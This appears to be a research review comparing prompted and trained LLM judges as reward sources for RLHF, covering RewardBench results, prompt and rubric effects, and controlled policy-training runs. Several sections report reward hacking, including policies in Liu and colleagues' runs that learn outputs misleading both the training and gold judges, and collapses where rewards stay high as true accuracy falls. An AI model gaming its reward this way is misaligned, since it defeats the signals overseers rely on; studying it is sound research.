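There seems to be no independent replication, and no published reply that clarifies the starting score. I'd treat the result as weak evidence that a trained adapter is a safer reward source than a prompt on the same 7B model, and almost no evidence about the size of the advantage. I wouldn't use the 44-point gap between the LoRA and zero-shot judges to decide whether to collect 10,000 labels.

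## What tests on fixed preference pairs show

The quickest way to test a judge is on a fixed set of questions whose answers already have reliable labels. The judge picks the best answer to each question, and the labels show whether it picked correctly. The test needs no policy or training run, and other researchers can repeat it on the same data.

In independent tests, zero-shot judges built on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models scored well below the 87% to 92% accuracy that Agnihotri and Pandey reported for such models. Worked examples raise accuracy by a few percentage points. Training usually raises it more, though turning on a small model's built-in reasoning mode can help about as much as training. Accuracy on fixed pairs is a weak guide to which judge will train the best policy.

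### RewardBench and its harder successor

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in four slices:

| Slice | Pairs | What the judge has to tell apart |
|---|---:|---|
| Chat | 358 | Good and poor replies to ordinary requests |
| Chat-Hard | 456 | Replies of similar quality, or a good reply and a plausible one that misses the point |
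| Safety | 740 | Refusals and harmful replies, or helpful replies and needless refusals |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct and incorrect mathematics or code |

Some of these pairs are easy. In 100 of the Chat pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote one answer and Alpaca 7B, a far weaker early model, wrote the other. In 490 of the Safety pairs, the better answer is a refusal, so a judge that always preferred refusals would score 66% on the Safety pairs overall.

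The overall score depends on the averaging method. The Reasoning section weights mathematics and code equally, although it has more than twice as many code pairs as mathematics pairs. The original total also included, at half weight, a fifth section of about 17,000 pairs from older test sets. ArmoRM, the best open model in the 2024 paper, scored 89.0 with that section included, but averages 90.8 on the other four.

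The breakdown that Lambert and colleagues give has no training portion, which makes the "RewardBench-train" pairs in Agnihotri and Pandey's adapter data more suspicious.

By 2025 the best judges were scoring close to the benchmark's maximum. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists two that score 92.7%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, on which models score about 20 points lower. For most prompts, the judge has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25% rather than 50%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots, so judges are less likely to have seen them in training.

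RewardBench 2 covers factuality, mathematics, safety, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u) and focus (whether an answer keeps to the question). A sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge does well on it by scoring every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring "red" to "green". In online training, GRPO would turn a groundless preference for "red" into an update to the model being trained.

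In Malik and colleagues' results from June 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the top score, 84.1. The best general-purpose model used as a prompted judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 79.5. Lail and Markham reached 85.8% with a prompted judge in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), but they left out Ties and appear to weight every prompt equally instead of every domain. Skywork's model would still score higher by that method, at about 89%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) also omits Ties, but its judges see all four answers together, whereas Lail and Markham's judges score them one at a time. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

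### How accurate is a small prompted judge?

Papers on trained judges usually test the untrained model too, and these baselines are a useful check on the three-way study. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests three Qwen3 models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The averages in the table weight the four slices equally.

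| Prompted judge | Reported by | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yu and colleagues, from the leaderboard | 80.7 | 49.8 | 64.0 | 68.1 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Huang and colleagues | 94.4 | 56.9 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | Jayarao and colleagues | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | Jayarao and colleagues | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |
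| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Yu and colleagues, from the leaderboard | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yu and colleagues | 96.6 | 76.1 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 87.0 |

Agnihotri and Pandey report 91.5% for a zero-shot judge on Qwen2.5-7B, which is probably too high. It is 14 points above Huang and colleagues' figure. A different average can't explain the gap, since weighting the slices by their number of pairs gives 77.2 instead of 77.4. A better prompt might explain some of it, but Huang's and Yu's teams separately tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and got 86.5 and 87.0, so the result doesn't seem very sensitive to ordinary differences in wording. At 91.5%, a 7B model with a one-line rubric would also beat GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has more than four times as many parameters.

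A figure near 90% is more believable for Qwen3-8B, because the smaller Qwen3-4B reaches 89.7% when it reasons first. A score that high would be surprising for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off.

The slices also show where small judges fail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is right on 94% of the Chat pairs but only 57% of the Chat-Hard pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It can recognise a poor answer, but it can't reliably detect one that looks good and doesn't do what the prompt asked. Training with such a judge rewards a policy for writing answers of that kind.

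### What wording, rubrics and repeated calls add

An early test of prompt wording showed modest gains. On the difficult pairs in *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o scored 50.9% when the prompt asked only for its preference and 56.6% when the prompt told it to write its own answer first and then analyse both candidates. GPT-4o-mini scored only 50% with the second prompt.

More specific criteria help most where the general prompt emphasizes the wrong qualities. Lail and Markham gained three points by adding one sentence to GPT-5.4's prompt, mainly because accuracy in mathematics rose by 12 points. The standard prompt lists creativity and depth among the qualities to consider, while the added sentence was an instruction to check the steps and the final answer. The extra sentence made no clear difference on tasks with precise instructions.

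Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each part of RewardBench. With reasoning off, the rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by an average of 4.9 points. Accuracy on safety improved most, from 84% to 95%, compared with 88% when the model reasoned without a rubric. This makes sense, because whether to refuse a request is partly a matter of policy, and a judge can't work out the benchmark makers' policy by reasoning alone.

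Both studies chose the criteria using the benchmark's own categories. In a training run, somebody would first have to sort the prompts into categories, and a misclassified prompt would get the wrong criteria, so the gains may be smaller.

Averaging several scores helped GPT-5.4 more than better criteria did. Lail and Markham ran the model at temperature 1 with reasoning off and asked for eight scores per answer instead of one. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.5%, at five times the cost, and most of that gain came from the first three scores. Adding the criteria raised accuracy to 83.6%.

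Much of this improvement seems to come from breaking ties. With single scores, GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of prompts, and the researchers counted every tie as an error. With eight scores, ties fell to 4.5%. If nothing else changed, averaging picked the right answer in about 62% of the ties it broke. A developer who hosts the judge might get a similar benefit from one call by using the expected score, at least when the judge gives its score without a rationale.

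#### A prompt that looked better than it was

Tuning a prompt on a few labelled answers can make a judge look far more accurate than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. With a prompt tuned on 15 code directories, the judge gave the exact reference score for 80% of those directories, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes those 15, the judge matched just 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

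Besides overfitting, labelling mistakes could explain some of the judge's apparent errors. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, but a language model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39.

Four successive rewrites of the rubric did not improve agreement, which started at 46.3% and stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. Moving the rationale ahead of the score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The difference is only five directories, but it favours the rationale-first order used in the example prompt for customer support.

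### Examples compared with reasoning

Few-shot judges have given mixed results since the early work on AI feedback. In 2023, Lee and colleagues varied their labelling prompts and found that the model's choices generally moved closer to human ones when they asked it to reason, while adding examples helped on only some tasks.

Jayarao and colleagues compared the two methods on the same models, and also measured the computation each one needed. They gave the judge three, five or seven labelled pairs as examples. They showed every test pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first answer wouldn't affect the result. For Qwen3-4B, averaged over the four slices:

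| Added to the plain prompt | Accuracy | Gain in points | Compute per judgment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 79.1% | – | 1.0× |
| Three examples | 82.2% | 3.1 | 3.7× |
| Five examples | 83.3% | 4.2 | 5.8× |
| Seven examples | 83.6% | 4.5 | 8.2× |
| A rubric | 84.0% | 4.9 | 1.3× |
| A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 6.2 | 1.4× |
| Reasoning mode | 89.7% | 10.5 | 1.8× |

Seven examples added less than half as much accuracy as reasoning did and used over four times the compute. Most of the benefit came from the first three examples. Prefix caching would considerably reduce the compute needed for the examples in a training loop, so this comparison probably overstates how much they would use there.

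The examples helped mainly on Chat-Hard, by 9 points, and Safety, by 7.5. On Reasoning, they added 2 points, while the reasoning mode added 19. A gain of only 2 points makes it hard to attribute the policy's 17-point lead on school mathematics in the three-way study to six demonstrations.

Even with its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, scored under 50% on Chat-Hard and Safety. Prompting a model to reason is also less effective than training it to reason. When Huang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason before judging, its accuracy stayed at 77.5%, while the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 68.8% to 58.8%.

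A single example may do little more than help the judge use its scoring scale. Lail and Markham put one scored answer in GPT-5.4's prompt, which added one to two points. An example from an unrelated category worked as well as one from the same category when both showed a good answer. When they averaged eight scores, the example added almost nothing. But GPT-5.4 had supplied the example's score, so the example contained no information about how people would have marked the answer. Verdicts corrected by a human expert might well help more.

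### What training adds

The clearest evidence on LoRA judges comes from EnGRICH, where Li and colleagues tested each trained judge against the same model without training. They used seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2:

| Judge | Training pairs | Average of seven benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0 | 62.9 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 46.2 |
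| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for correct verdicts | 60,000 | 65.9 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, full EnGRICH method | 60,000 | 69.2 | 65.4 |
| Gemma3-12B, untrained | 0 | 63.1 | 44.1 |
| Gemma3-12B, imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 65.2 | 52.9 |
| Gemma3-12B, rewarded for correct verdicts | 60,000 | 67.4 | 55.6 |
| Gemma3-12B, full EnGRICH method | 60,000 | 70.3 | 59.9 |

The full method gained 13 and 16 points on RewardBench 2, and 6 to 7 points on average across all seven benchmarks. Rewarding correct verdicts alone gave about half of the average gain or a little more, so a developer with ordinary preference labels and no written critiques could still expect an improvement. Imitating human critiques was less dependable and made Qwen3-4B worse.

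HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, and LitBench, which covers creative writing, supplied both training data and test questions. The trained Qwen3-4B judge improved by only 5 points on HelpSteer3 and 3 on LitBench, less than on RewardBench 2, so the overlap between training and test sources can't explain most of the improvement.

A bigger reservation is that Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, turning it on raised the same model's accuracy by 10.5 points without any training. The benchmarks differ, so the two gains can't be compared directly. Still, the untrained model's reasoning mode is a baseline worth testing before training an adapter on a reasoning model.

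#### Trained judges that may not use LoRA

Other studies show that training helps, although not specifically with LoRA. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 9,800 examples, first teaching it to reason about its verdicts and then rewarding correct verdicts. This raised its RewardBench score from 77.4% to 85.3%. Training on 707 carefully chosen examples with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 was enough to reach 80%.

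The choice of training data can matter as much as the amount. When Huang's team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to give verdicts without reasoning, one preference dataset raised its accuracy from 68.8% to 72.2%, and another lowered it to 54.6%.

Yu and colleagues trained a 7B judge on 73,000 examples, and it scored 88.2%. In their cleanest comparison, training on 20,000 pairs of good and bad judgments raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score from 87.0% to 91.8%. Their learning rate of 0.00002 is typical of full fine-tuning, which changes every weight in the model.

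A judge that scores one answer at a time needs a different kind of test, because a training loop uses the scores themselves and not just which answer scores higher. Zhang and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between such a judge's scores and reference scores, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship. Their reinforcement learning method raised the correlation for Qwen3-32B by 0.18 over the untrained model and by 0.08 over supervised fine-tuning. The method penalises a judge more the further its score is from the reference. Training with a reward for exact matches alone, which treats a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the right score is 5, gave worse correlations.

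These figures don't show whether a judge trained with LoRA is less accurate than a fully fine-tuned one, because the models, data and tests differ from EnGRICH's. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA and full fine-tuning can perform equally well in reinforcement learning, but its experiments didn't test judging.

In independent tests, a prompted Qwen2.5-7B judge is about 77% accurate, and trained judges built on the same family of 7B models are 85% to 88% accurate. Agnihotri and Pandey's three-way study reports 91.5% for the prompted judge and 95.5% for the trained one, and both figures look too high. But the gap between prompted and trained judges is about 8 to 11 points in the independent tests and only 4 in the study, so the study may understate how much training improves accuracy.

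### Why a high score may not carry over to training

#### Contamination and lucky verdicts

A judge may have been trained on test data or optimised for the benchmark. Yu and colleagues excluded some models from their comparison because test data had leaked into the models' training sets. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves. They suspect that developers had been optimising for the older benchmark.

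Training data can also resemble a test without copying it. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution is a reference answer and the incorrect one comes from a language model. A trained judge could score well by recognising the style of the reference answers, but this would be useless in online RLHF, where the policy writes every answer. Yu and colleagues trained on mathematics data from the same source, PRM800K, and made sure that correct answers were equally likely to have either style. Other developers may not have done this.

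A judge can also choose correctly for bad reasons, and RewardBench would still count its verdict as a success. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to compare the critiques their Gemma3-12B judge gave for its correct verdicts with human critiques. With the full method, 17% of the judge's critiques were unreliable, compared with 26% without the reward for critique quality.

#### The policy's own answers

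The two answers in a benchmark pair often come from different models, or one contains a deliberate error. Under GRPO, all the answers in a group come from the same policy and can be nearly identical. A judge that does well on the benchmark may be much less accurate on these, as happened with the reward model that Razin and colleagues trained only on other models' answers.

#### Correlation with trained policies

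Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict useful results. They first used 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and a reward model selects one. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven test sets. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they selected.

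The link was much weaker when the same model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, was trained with PPO using 17 of the reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies that were about equally good and close to the DPO version.

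Some reward models with top benchmark scores failed to improve the policy. This happened mostly when the reward model and the policy started from different models, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct for the reward model and Tulu for the policy. Reward models also did worse when they were trained on different kinds of prompts from those in the PPO run. Best-of-N sampling avoids part of this problem because the policy doesn't change, so the reward model doesn't have to score the unfamiliar answers a policy can produce as it trains.

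These experiments may even make PPO look more tolerant of flawed reward models than it is. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so if a policy improved and later began to exploit its reward model, the results would not show the decline. They also tested only scalar reward models, so it is still an open question whether a prompted judge needs to share the policy's origins.

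*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. A negative correlation can easily arise in such a group, where the real differences are small and some models lead because they were optimised for the test. Together with the PPO results, this finding suggests using these benchmarks to reject weak judges, then choosing among the rest with a short training run.

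EnGRICH provides a little evidence that a judge's accuracy on static tests predicts how well it trains a policy. Li and colleagues used four of their trained Gemma3-12B judges to train the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for 100 steps each. The judge with the highest average accuracy produced the best policy on all three tests, and the least accurate produced the worst. Training with three of the judges lowered the policy's score for following precise instructions from 84.8% to about 84%, while training with EnGRICH's judge raised it to 87.1%. The comparison did not include the untrained Gemma3-12B as a judge, so it doesn't measure how much better a policy becomes when a developer replaces a prompt with an adapter.

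## Other controlled training runs with prompted and trained judges

The most direct way to find out what an adapter adds to a prompt is to train the same policy against each judge and have an independent evaluator grade the results. Besides Agnihotri and Pandey's three-way study, several experiments make part of this comparison. In these experiments, zero-shot judges did fairly well on mathematics as long as the training data included some problems with known answers. The results for trained judges are more worrying, because some agreed closely with their labels on fixed answers, yet every policy trained against them showed severe reward hacking.

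### Early runs with GPT-3 and direct RLAIF

Kwon and colleagues used GPT-3 as the judge. They had an unusually good evaluation measure because they defined the true reward for each game themselves and kept it out of training. In the Ultimatum Game and the matrix games, the agents learned by deep Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action. In a longer negotiation task, the agent bargained with a fixed partner over books, hats and balls. GPT-3 judged whether the agent had bargained in a requested style, such as stubborn (repeating the same proposal) or versatile (never repeating one).

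| Task | Kind of prompt | GPT-3's verdicts correct | Agent correct with GPT-3's rewards | Agent correct with control rewards | Agent correct with true rewards |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ultimatum Game | Few-shot | 91% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | Zero-shot | 61% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Negotiation | Few-shot | 90% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

In the few-shot tasks, the control was a small reward model trained on the examples in the prompt. In the matrix games, the control was GPT-3 with a prompt that left out the objective.

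GPT-3, the few-shot judge, had its largest advantage over the small reward model when examples were scarce. In the Ultimatum Game, the two did about equally well with ten examples, but only GPT-3 stayed accurate with a single example and a short explanation. Removing the explanation lowered the accuracy of GPT-3's verdicts by 32 points and that of the agents by 29, which is a good reason to include explanations in demonstrations. In the negotiation task, the reward model would have needed hundreds more labelled examples to match GPT-3, which had three.

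The accuracy of the verdicts did not reliably predict how well the agents performed. In the matrix games, a GPT-3 verdict counted as wrong if it named any wrong outcome, but an agent needed to learn only one right outcome, so verdicts that were 61% accurate produced agents that were 88% accurate. For the versatile style, the small reward model was about as accurate as GPT-3 because it labelled 96% of negotiations "not versatile", and about 70% of them weren't. Agents trained with this reward model almost never received a reward, so they had very little to learn from, and they did much worse than those trained with GPT-3.

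Kwon and colleagues also asked ten people to choose a style and supply three examples. The participants rated the resulting agents 3.7 out of 5 for matching the style, compared with 1.6 for agents trained to do the opposite. The test is easy to pass, but it uses human evaluators and objectives that nobody had written as a formula.

Because the zero-shot and few-shot prompts were for different games, these experiments can't show which kind of prompt is better.

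Lee and colleagues' result for direct RLAIF is more trustworthy than many later ones because people, rather than a language model, compared the policies. The raters preferred the policy trained with direct scoring, so turning the judge's preferences into a separate reward model seems to have lost something useful. Lee's team also found that RLAIF could improve a policy when the labelling model was the same checkpoint the policy started from, so a judge doesn't have to be stronger than the policy to be useful. However, they didn't train a policy against a judge tuned with an adapter.

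### A zero-shot judge in place of known answers

Mathematics makes it possible to compare a judge with an almost perfect source of rewards. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained small models on problems with and without known answers. For the problems without answers, a frozen Qwen3-8B judge read each solution and gave a one-word verdict, yes or no. The reward was

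$$r=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})}{\tau}\right)$$

At $\tau=1$, this is the usual yes/no reward, which is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A larger $\tau$ moves rewards towards 0.5, so a reward of 0.9 at $\tau=1$ becomes 0.75 at $\tau=2$. Shen and colleagues also set rewards below a threshold to zero, so that a policy gains nothing by making a solution that is almost certainly wrong look slightly more plausible.

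The first policy was Galactica-125M, a small 2022 model that learned to write its solutions as Python programs. Shen and colleagues trained it with PPO after supervised fine-tuning and checked the programs' answers on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school problems.

| Reward during training | Training questions | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 7,356 | 25.3% | 32.3% |
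| Match with the correct answer | 7,356 | 30.5% | 31.3% |
| Match with GPT-4's answer | 385,461 | 36.0% | 51.0% |
| Zero-shot judge | 385,461 | 33.1% | 44.7% |
| Trained reranker | 385,461 | 33.0% | 46.3% |
| Judge and reranker together | 385,461 | 40.7% | 50.7% |

Shen and colleagues emphasise that training with the judge worked better than training using correct answers, but the judge's run had 52 times as many questions. GPT-4's answers to the same questions are a fairer comparison. Although they contain mistakes, training with them produced a better policy than training with the judge, by 3 points on GSM8K and 6 on SVAMP. Shen and colleagues describe this baseline as falling short of their proposed rewards, but on GSM8K only the judge and reranker combined beat it.

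The comparison with the reranker is more favourable to the judge. The reranker is a 6.7-billion-parameter Galactica model trained to estimate whether a solution is correct, so it acts as a scalar reward model for such problems. The two policies' scores differed by two of GSM8K's 1,319 problems. A general model answering a yes/no question, with no labels of its own, therefore matched a grader built for the task.

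The two graders were also about equally accurate on 200 pairs of GSM8K solutions, at 88.0% for the judge and 87.5% for the reranker. On SVAMP pairs, the judge was more accurate, at 93.0% against 80.5%, but the policy trained with the reranker did slightly better on SVAMP problems. This may be because the training questions resembled GSM8K, where the graders were about equally accurate.

Using both graders added more than 7 points on GSM8K. Shen and colleagues say the two supply different training signals, which seems plausible. If the judge and the reranker make different mistakes, a solution that only one of them overrates gets much less credit than one that both rate highly.

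#### Collapses without known answers

Training on learned rewards alone was unstable. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Galactica-125M and CodeGen-350M as starting policies, both fine-tuned on SVAMP. They trained each policy once on only the judge's rewards and once on only the reranker's. Three of the four runs collapsed, meaning that true accuracy fell sharply while the rewards stayed high. The exception was Galactica trained with the judge, which had an accuracy of 44.5%.

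Adding exact-match rewards on 3,043 SVAMP problems prevented all three collapses. Galactica then reached 47.0% with the judge and known answers, compared with 40.1% with known answers alone. For CodeGen, adding the judge made almost no difference (41.8% versus 41.4%), but adding both graders raised accuracy to 46.6%.

In April 2026, the abstract of the first version, *Reinforcement Learning-based Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, described the method as "label-free". The revised title uses "semi-supervised", which fits the results better. A developer with a few thousand known answers should probably use them even if the judge could grade everything.

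Training with both graders and known answers reached 44.7% on GSM8K, one of the paper's higher scores, when the unlabelled questions came from GSM-Plus, a set of only 9,233. Shen and colleagues credit the quality of these questions, but the score should be discounted heavily because GSM-Plus consists of variations on GSM8K's test problems. The policy therefore trained on questions very similar to the test, although without their answers. Its SVAMP score was only 32.5%, compared with 42.6% after training on the larger set.

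The benefit was also smaller for a larger policy. Galactica-6.7B went from 69.1% to 70.4% on GSM8K when the judge was used alongside the known answers. That is a gain of about 17 problems, which could easily be chance. Its gain on SVAMP, from 69.4% to 74.2%, was more convincing.

#### The same questions, with and without answers

The tests on AIME, an American mathematics competition, include a comparison with equal amounts of data. The policy was Qwen3-0.6B with its reasoning mode on, and the judge was Qwen3.5-9B. Shen and colleagues trained on 919 problems from 1983 to 2023 and tested on the 90 from 2024 to 2026, with 32 attempts at each. These are the plain averages over the three test years:

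| Reward | Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| None (starting policy) | – | 12.4% |
| Match with the correct answer | 919 | 12.3% |
| Zero-shot judge | 919 | 13.9% |
| Zero-shot judge | 919, plus 14,110 others | 15.6% |
| Correct answers and judge | Both sets | 17.5% |

It's surprising that a judge without the answers could be more useful than the answers themselves. The difference on 919 problems is small enough to be noise, but there is a plausible explanation. If a policy solves one problem in eight and all problems are equally difficult, about 40% of groups of seven, the size used here, would contain no correct solution. Exact matching can't rank the solutions in those groups, while the judge can still give more credit to one that was nearly right. However, the judge may also score wrong solutions differently for arbitrary reasons, and GRPO amplifies those differences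 too.

### Rubrics as rewards

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) gave the judge a detailed rubric for every question, whereas a yes/no judging prompt leaves the standard for a good solution mostly to the judge. GPT-OSS-120B turned about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B was the frozen judge. It read the source passage, the rubric and the policy's answer, and awarded points for each criterion. The reward was the share of available points awarded, or zero if the program couldn't parse the judge's reply.

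Bhattarai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, sampling 32 answers to each of 64 prompts per step, with a KL coefficient of 0.01. The policy saw only the question. On held-out questions, its share of the rubric points rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for a version fine-tuned on example answers. The same judge supplied the rewards and graded this test, so some of the gain could be reward hacking.

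Four outside benchmarks give a better idea of what the policy learned:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The GSM8K gain is only about 12 problems. The GPQA gains look too large to be chance, and Bhattarai and colleagues suggest that the policy became better at scientific reasoning. But GPQA questions have four options, so the starting policy scored no better than guessing. It might have known more answers than its score reflected and lost marks for unreadable or unfinished responses, which training on structured answers could have fixed. The two GPQA scores are also not independent, because Diamond is a subset of Main.

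Bhattarai and colleagues argue that a rubric reduces noise in the reward. If the judge's errors on each criterion are independent and have variance $v$, the variance of the total error is

$$v\sum_j\alpha_j^2$$

where $\alpha_j$ is criterion $j$'s share of the total weight. With Agnihotri and Pandey's five weights (0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05), the sum is 0.25, so the typical error would be half as large as for a single score with the same noise. The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. The judge writes all its scores in one reply, and if a confident tone impresses it on one criterion, the same tone will probably raise its scores on the others too.

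The experiment can't separate the benefit of the rubric from that of the source passage, because it has one training run and no control in which the same judge gives a single overall score. The judge can also check answers against the passage, so the results provide little evidence about zero-shot judging without such a reference.

Other researchers used rubrics as rewards in 2025. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues gave each question its own criteria. Shen and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that a plain score without a reference answer makes a poor reward. Zhou and colleagues used checklists to guide the policy as it generated a response and then to reward that response.

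In Shen and colleagues' own test on mathematics, scoring with a rubric was less accurate than the yes/no reward. When Qwen3-8B used a rubric to score GSM8K solutions from 1 to 10, it put the correct solution above the incorrect one in 74.5% of pairs, against 88.0% for the yes/no reward. Ties counted as errors, and whole-number scores produce many more ties. The researchers also used one rubric for all the GSM8K problems to save computation, so they didn't test criteria written for each question.

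### Judges trained to copy a stronger judge

The fullest evidence on trained judges comes from Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale. They studied whether judges that do well on fixed answers also train good policies, and whether having the judge reason before scoring helps. They used GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort as a gold judge, meaning a stronger model that stands in for the true objective and never rewards the policy directly.

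The gold judge first scored answers from Tulu 3, an open collection of preference data, which gave about 164,000 training examples. Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. The judges without reasoning learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

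$$R=1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold score and $\hat s$ the judge's. If the gold score is 9, a judge that gives 7 earns 0.95 and one that gives 0 earns nothing. Unreadable scores earned −1.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies with GRPO: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. At intervals during training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. The gold judge had also labelled the training data for the other judges, so a drop in a policy's gold scores can't be explained by those judges having been trained to a different standard.

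#### High agreement, poor policies

Training made the judges agree much more closely with the gold judge on fixed answers, which is the usual test. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Qwen3-14B without reasoning rose from 41.7 to 87.8.

The judges without reasoning failed at every size in the policy runs. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall at any of the four strengths Liu and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

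The gold scores of policies trained with the fully trained 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Part of this rise came from the policies learning to write outputs that misled both the gold judge and the judge used in training.

Agreement on fixed answers doesn't explain which judges avoided the fall:

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | What happened to the policies' gold scores |
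|---|---:|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising to high levels |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising to high levels |

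The 14B judge agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet its policies ended up with much lower gold scores. This mismatch was even clearer when the 14B judge was both trained with and graded policies using rubrics that the gold judge had written for each prompt. That version had the highest agreement in the table, but its policies still learned to hack the reward. On fixed answers, rubrics helped an untrained 14B judge far more than the trained one, raising its agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but Liu and colleagues didn't report a policy trained with that combination.

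Judges that learned to reason only by reinforcement learning, without imitating the gold judge's reasoning, were almost as accurate but led to the same decline. Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the 8B judge on shorter reasoning by the gold judge. Agreement was 79.9 with an average of 43 tokens of reasoning and 86.0 with 200 tokens, and reward hacking was worse with 43. Neither version did as well on average as the one that wrote about 980 tokens.

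Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge benefits from learning the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. The policy results support this, but evaluating policies by gold score favors such a judge. The judge probably shares some of the gold judge's errors, so a policy that learns to exploit them will still earn high gold scores. Human raters might have ranked the judges differently.

The judges' training data may also have made them easier to exploit. Liu and colleagues trained the judges only on answers from other models, because they wanted the judges to work for any policy. The 738 examples used to measure agreement came from the same collection. High agreement therefore showed that the judges could grade ordinary, familiar answers, but the policies no longer wrote such answers late in training. Training the judges on the policy's own answers might have helped, as in Razin and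 colleagues' experiment.

A smaller test with pairwise Qwen3-8B judges and a Llama policy showed the same pattern. The trained judge without reasoning picked the gold judge's preferred answer 90.0% of the time, and the reasoning judge picked it 94.8% of the time. Only the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept its gains as scored by the gold judge.

#### The untrained judge as a control

An experiment in the appendix comes closest to comparing a zero-shot judge with a trained one. Liu and colleagues trained the same policies using the original Qwen3-4B, with reasoning on, as the judge. The policies' scores from this judge rose quickly, but their scores from the gold judge improved very little. Gold scores were far higher when the judge was the same model trained on the gold judge's reasoning and scores.

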